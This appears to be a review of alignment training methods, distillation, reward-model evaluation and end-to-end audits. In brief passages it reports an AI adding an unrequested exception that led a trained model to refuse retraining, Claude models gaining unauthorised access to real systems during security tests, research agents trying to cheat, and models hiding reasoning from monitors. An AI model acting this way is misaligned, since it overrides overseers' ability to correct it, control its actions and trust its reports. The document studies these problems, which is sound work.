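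The model has to produce reasoning that cites the rules when they are no longer in its context, so it has to memorise them. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar method, in which the teacher sees a worked solution and the student does not, leads to overconfidence. But the rules stay the same across problems, so the student can store them in its weights, whereas it won't have a worked solution for each new problem.

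OpenAI used the method for its o-series models. It reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training.

### Why students still differ from the teacher

Smaller models usually get this training by imitating a larger model's reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested every pairing of seven teacher models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and six student models (0.5 to 14 billion). Each teacher saw a written policy for the type of request, and each student trained on the teacher's reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

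Students became safer. Under repeated attempts to elicit harmful answers, a 7-billion-parameter student produced them 18% of the time, down from 68%. Larger teachers were safer themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers also made students less capable. The 14-billion-parameter student's scores on maths and general knowledge fell by about half when it learned from the smallest teacher.

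The researchers traced the unsafe answers to the student's behaviour before distillation. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. They then compared the student with the same model before distillation. The two had more similar token probabilities and internal activations on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The student had learned the teacher's way of reasoning but sometimes reverted to its old behaviour.

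To use this, the researchers picked from each set of eight answers the one on which the student's activations least resembled those of its earlier version. Compared with taking a single answer, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% in students that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The same method had almost no effect on models with ordinary instruction training, which suggests that the leftover behaviour is particular to this kind of distillation.

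The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. A refusal that cites policy would look unlike anything the earlier model wrote, whatever causes the unsafe answers. Before reinforcement learning, choosing the least familiar answer also lowered scores by 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge, so it discards some good behaviour too. One model, Llama-3-Guard-8B, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and served as a judge of safety, so any unsafe content it misses would not show up in the results.

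A simpler reason to expect a gap is that these students train only on the passages their teacher cited, never on the policy itself. The specification therefore passes through one more stage before it reaches them.

### Fresh human labels late in the chain

A late round of human labels can provide information about which of a particular assistant's answers are wrong, which a specification cannot. The assistant needs this information to follow even a clear rule such as "Match your confidence to your accuracy."

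Suppose people check 400 answers that a finished student gave with 95% confidence and find that 80% are right, with a standard error of two percentage points. Dividing the log-odds of the student's confidence by ln(19)/ln(4) ≈ 2.1 turns 95% into 80%. If the student is overconfident to the same degree at every confidence level, the same correction turns 99% into 90% and 75% into 63%. A few hundred labels are enough here because they are used to estimate only one number, the divisor.

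Labels added at a late stage also avoid the errors introduced by earlier hand-offs. If a yes/no verdict passes through three hand-offs that are each 95% accurate, 0.43 of the original bit survives. If the final stage also receives a fresh label that is 95% accurate, with independent errors, the two together carry 0.80 of a bit. When they disagree, the fresh label is right three times out of four.

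Collecting new labels at a later stage helps less if the new raters share the earlier raters' misconceptions. These labels are therefore most useful when raters can check answers against a source, or when the labels record what the raters themselves want. As in iterative RLHF, the labels should cover answers that the current model writes.

### What a text loses

A specification is less precise than the term "the original objective" implies. For example, "Say when you are unsure" does not specify how unsure a model must be before it should say so. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores 0, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 90% for c = 9. Two careful readers could infer different thresholds from the same sentence, and so could two models.

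A model then turns the text into training data and may change it in the process. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes an attempt to make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude Opus 5.5, which was drafting the instructions for the training documents, added an unrequested exception for changes that a model finds abhorrent. The trained model kept refusing objectionable retraining no matter how many documents it was trained on, although the method worked for other unintuitive beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the exception may not fully explain the refusals.

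Training examples can each follow the original objective and still teach the model something nobody intended. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but they all called for a clarifying question, so the model learned to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". Similarly, an assistant trained only on questions it cannot answer would probably learn to hedge on everything. The team now has a language model look for patterns that recur across the whole dataset before training. When the team removed training answers that opened with emotional reassurance, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, although its score on the delusion test barely changed.

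Anthropic's own researchers disagree in emphasis about how broadly these methods work. Kutasov and colleagues credit principled training with making their models far safer. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Events during those seven months support the more pessimistic view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards during security tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

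These positions are compatible. The advice data and constitution documents improved behaviour in situations unlike the training data, but Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. An assistant can retain the principle from earlier training and still learn in a later stage to put finishing the task first because that earns more reward.

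### Choices for a developer

The results favour writing down reasons and trade-offs, using numbers where a word such as "unsure" would be open to interpretation, and then using the text more than once. Documents suit midtraining, before the model has learned to chat. Google DeepMind's team had more success starting from a pretrained checkpoint, and found that mixing ordinary chat examples into the later data helped to protect other skills. Documents without demonstrations are unlikely to work well, because a model can easily describe a trait without showing it. If money is short, it should go to the step that rewrites the answers against the specification, and a person should read the instructions given to the model that does the writing.

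Most of the evidence that these effects last comes from runs in which later training also rewarded good conduct. A developer planning a long run on maths and code should therefore expect to need the specification again afterwards, in the reward model's prompt or in another round of examples. In distillation, too, the student model can train on the specification directly and should not depend on whatever its teacher happened to quote.

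For now, reading a model's reasoning is a useful way to check whether it applies the rules. Lindsey warns that this check is becoming less reliable because newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

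## Measuring the loss from end to end

A developer can follow all of this advice and still not know whether the finished model does what people wanted. Most measurements made during training compare a stage's output with the signal that stage received, and that signal may already have been wrong.

### Three numbers that need not agree

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this problem objective mismatch. The term comes from research on agents that plan using learned predictions of their surroundings, where the most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best plans. In RLHF, developers use three different measures. They judge the reward model by the percentage of held-out preference labels it predicts correctly, which Lambert and Calandra put at 60–75% at most in practice. They train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and they judge the finished model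 by benchmarks, human raters or AI judges.

Training doesn't force these numbers to move together. For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task. DPO ties the reward model and the policy together, but the final evaluation is still separate.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks among finished answers, but are much less reliable for predicting how good a policy it will train. Reliable predictions of policy quality would let developers skip many expensive training runs.

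In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests. Scores on their benchmark correlated with the results at 0.87. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided the reward model suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a top model's recipe instead of using the model itself.

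Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies against 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true objective. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reason is that some errors help. If the policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, training on the true reward can stall at the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low avoids this delay. The team also tried an accuracy measure that ignores ranking mistakes when the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training moves away from those answers anyway. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but still weakly.

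Other papers report similar results. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score. The gap also appears outside language. On 12 control tasks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), some reward models fitted the preferences markedly better than others, but all led to policies that performed similarly.

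*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward rose. RRM-32B had more often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's use of bullet points. Across the reward models tested, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and the policies' results was only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96.

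That contrast depends heavily on the one collapse. For the six reward models other than RRM-32B, the paper's scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking reasons is still worthwhile, because a collapse is what a developer most wants to foresee, but six or seven reward models are too few to establish how well this check works.

### Fixing the human judgements

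Since no intermediate number is reliable enough, an end-to-end audit starts with a set of human judgements that no stage trains on. The judges should work from a written statement of the intended objective and have the time and sources to check facts. Nobody should use the set to choose checkpoints or settings, because that would train the model on it indirectly. Automated researchers need particular care because they may try to cheat. A monitor found such attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from Anthropic's alignment agents.

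The choice of judges can determine the result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference. An audit report should therefore state who judged and why their view represents the intended objective.

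Agreement among AI judges is no substitute for agreement with humans. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their ratings had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the humans' average. Disagreement among the humans must explain some of this weak correlation, since they hardly agreed at all on comprehensiveness.

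The developer should also measure how often the human judges agree with each other, because this limits the score that any stage can reach. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) quotes agreement rates of 81% and 66% from two well-known comparisons of chatbots. If every comparison has one right verdict and people err independently, two people who agree 81% of the time are each right about 89% of the time. A perfect stage would therefore match either person's verdict on only 89% of items. At 66% agreement, it would match on 78%. The majority verdict of three people from the group with 81% agreement would be right 97% of the time, which leaves more room to detect a loss.

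### Scoring each stage on the final model's answers

A reward model that accurately scores the answers it was trained on can misjudge those the finished model writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace overoptimisation to this shift in the answers being scored. The audit therefore needs two sets of answers to the same questions, one written by the models that supplied the original training data and one by the finished model.

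The raters and the reward model choose between answers, so the developer can count how often their choices match the panel's. To test the raters, the developer has the original workforce judge the new pairs under the original instructions. The policy and the student write answers, so the panel has to judge what percentage of those are acceptable. The rate of agreement and the rate of acceptable answers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

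Where an answer key exists, the developer can check the reward against it throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 answers per run. Its reward model's estimates of the probability that an answer was right were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The reward model's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy, because on some groups of answers neither reward gave the policy much to learn from.

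An agent's success rate doesn't show how it worked. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the sequences of actions that ten coding agents took, such as searching, editing and running tests. The difference between a distilled student's habits and its teacher's was about half that between other pairs of models. If the intended objective includes running tests before submitting code, the panel should also judge whether the agent does so.

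### Swapping or skipping a stage

Scores like these show where agreement is low, but not which stage caused it. To find out, the developer changes one stage, reruns everything after it and has the panel judge the result. Lambert and Calandra likewise advise holding the rest of the process fixed while studying one part.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions several times, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. Each judge decided whether an answer met a list of criteria. Four of the judges were probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a language model's internal activations, and the fifth wrote its verdict as text. The middle column gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers, averaged over met and unmet criteria (macro-F1).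 The last column gives GPT-4o's score for the trained policy, which scored 0.232 before training.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8 billion, written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the most accurate judge produced the weakest policy, while training with the least accurate produced the second-best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly all the policy's answers extreme scores, leaving too little variation to learn from. This explanation fits Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance. GPT-4o's scores might favour the probes, because it had also labelled their training data. But in a blind check, members of the research team preferred the best policy's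 answer to the original model's on 72 of 100 questions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that a single training run mixes each stage's effect with what that stage inherited, because each stage starts from the previous one's model. They skipped and reordered stages to compare five training paths, using survey questions that divide demographic groups and training data that favoured one group's answers by a known amount. When the models answered directly, all five paths exaggerated this imbalance on questions the data covered. The exaggeration was smallest when imitation was followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning, and it grew when the last two stages were swapped.

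The result of a swap also depends on the data. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through training and found that imitation largely set them, while preference training on widely used datasets barely changed them. Preference training did change the models' values when the researchers used data built to contain a wider gap in values. A stage that looks harmless in one audit may therefore need another check when its data changes.

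### Rehearsing the chain

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint, so it helps to run the chain first with a trusted model in place of people. The trusted model labels the pairs, and the developer fits a reward model to those labels, trains a policy and distils a student. The trusted model also scores answers from each checkpoint, but the developer does not use these scores in training. This method extends the gold-reward experiments, and the oracle experiments on distillation, from one stage to the whole chain.

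The developer then plots the proxy score on the horizontal axis and the trusted model's score on the vertical axis. The proxy is the reward when plotting the policy and closeness to the teacher when plotting the student. A rising curve means the proxy is still useful. If the curve flattens, further training brings no benefit, and if it turns down, training has begun to do harm. A downturn during distillation needs a different fix from one during reinforcement learning.

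A rehearsal probably underestimates the loss, because one model's labels are more consistent than a crowd's. Flipping some labels at random imitates careless raters but not a shared bias, such as a preference for confident answers. To imitate such a bias, the developer can flip labels only in comparisons where an honestly hedged answer was preferred to a bluff.

### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. To audit the assistant that should admit when it is unsure, a developer asks it 2,000 new questions and has a panel that can check sources judge the answers. The panel accepts an answer if it is right and suitably confident, or if it expresses doubt where the model's best guess would have been wrong. The four training stages are labelling, reward modelling, reinforcement learning and distillation.

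| Stage | Measure | Original answers | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Agreement with panel | 80% | 78% |
| Reward model | Agreement with panel | 76% | 64% |
| Policy | Its own answers accepted | – | 71% |
| Student | Its own answers accepted | – | 66% |

The reward model scores nearly as well as the raters on the original answers. On the final model's answers, the raters' score stays about the same but the reward model's drops by 12 points, so the reward model has probably generalised badly from reasonable labels. To test this, the developer changes one stage at a time and reruns the later stages.

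| Run | Answers accepted | Doubt admitted when the best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 66% | 27% |
| More careful labels | 67% | 29% |
| Larger reward model, same labels | 73% | 45% |
| No distillation | 71% | 30% |

The larger reward model helps most, mainly because the model then admits doubt more often when it is unsure. Skipping distillation adds five points but hardly changes how often the model admits doubt. The policy's best guess is right on 1,300 of the questions and the student's on 1,200, so most of the loss at distillation is lost knowledge. The developer should therefore start with the reward model and collect new labels on the kinds of answers it misjudges. A different student may recover some of the lost knowledge.

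The one-point gain from careful labels may be due to chance. If two runs get different verdicts on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is one point. Training also adds variation, so the developer should rerun the unchanged chain with new random seeds. If changing the seeds alone moves the result by two points, only larger gains deserve attention. The combined gain from several changes may also be smaller than the sum of their separate gains, since two changes can fix the same fault.

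### How many judgements it takes

To detect a fall in agreement from p₁ to p₂ with a 5% significance level and 80% power, each stage needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements. A fall from 76% to 74% takes roughly 7,400 per stage, while a fall from 76% to 70% takes about 860.

Judging the same items at each stage reduces the number of items needed, because items on which both stages do equally well cancel out. The sum in square brackets then becomes d, the share of items on which exactly one of the two stages agrees with the panel. Detecting the two-point fall takes about 1,200 items if d is 6% and about 2,000 if d is 10%. The reduction is largest when the raters and the reward model judge identical pairs, and smaller for a policy and a student, because they write different answers to the same question.

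### When an AI judge drifts

Developers who repeat the audit after each release will be tempted to replace the panel with an AI judge, but a judge that matched the panel at first may not continue to do so. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human standards when the cases it evaluates change.

In one experiment, researchers had AI judges rate shop-chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 and periodically rewrote the judges' prompts so that their scores would match human ratings. After 214 of the 500 conversations, the mix of good and bad ones changed abruptly. In one set of runs, a GPT-5.4-nano judge with a tuned scoring guide had an average error of 0.37 points just before the change and 0.66 just after it. Two more rounds of tuning brought the error down to 0.52.

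This is weaker evidence that judges drift in general than it first appears. The published comparisons imply that, with its original, untuned prompt, the same judge's error fell from nearly 0.9 before the change to about 0.6 after it. The tuned prompt seems to have become too specialised to the earlier conversations. The experiment also assumed immediate human feedback on every case, which few developers have.

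A judge can also change because its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this by having the current judge regularly rescore anchors, a fixed set of answers with human labels. The product cannot affect the anchors, so a new gap between the judge's scores and the labels means the judge has changed.

Repeating a standard test for such a gap after every score, at the 5% level, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running stake that starts at 1. Each new score multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(q − g), where g is the current gap (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. This stake bets that the judge has become harsher, and a second stake bets the other way. If the judge has not changed, a stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no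 matter how often anyone checks it. With thresholds adjusted for several stakes at once, the method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs.

Anchors cannot reveal the kind of drift that Kleinkop and colleagues describe, because a fixed judge will keep scoring fixed answers the same way. Detecting this drift requires new human judgements of the model's current answers. A developer who relies on an AI judge needs both anchors and new human judgements.

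### What an audit cannot show

If the panel shares a misconception with the raters, a model that repeats it will score well at every stage. Checking sources helps catch factual errors, but not a shared taste for a certain tone or a shared blind spot about who might be harmed. A second panel with a different background can expose some of these errors, though not those that both panels share.

Tests also miss rare failures. If 2,000 answers contain no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 failures per million answers. Anthropic notes that some failures are so rare or so recent that no benchmark exists for them. Detecting a model that behaves well only to please a grader requires something like Højmark and colleagues' contrastive test.

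The audit also cannot predict behaviour that appears only after further training. Liu and colleagues compared models that ended up favouring the same group's opinions but had started differently. One intervention that changed the weights flipped 36% of answers in models that had been neutral after their first stage, but 20% in those that had favoured that group from the start. The final agreement score did not show which history a model had. Anyone who trains the model further, or distils it into another, needs to run the audit again on the result.
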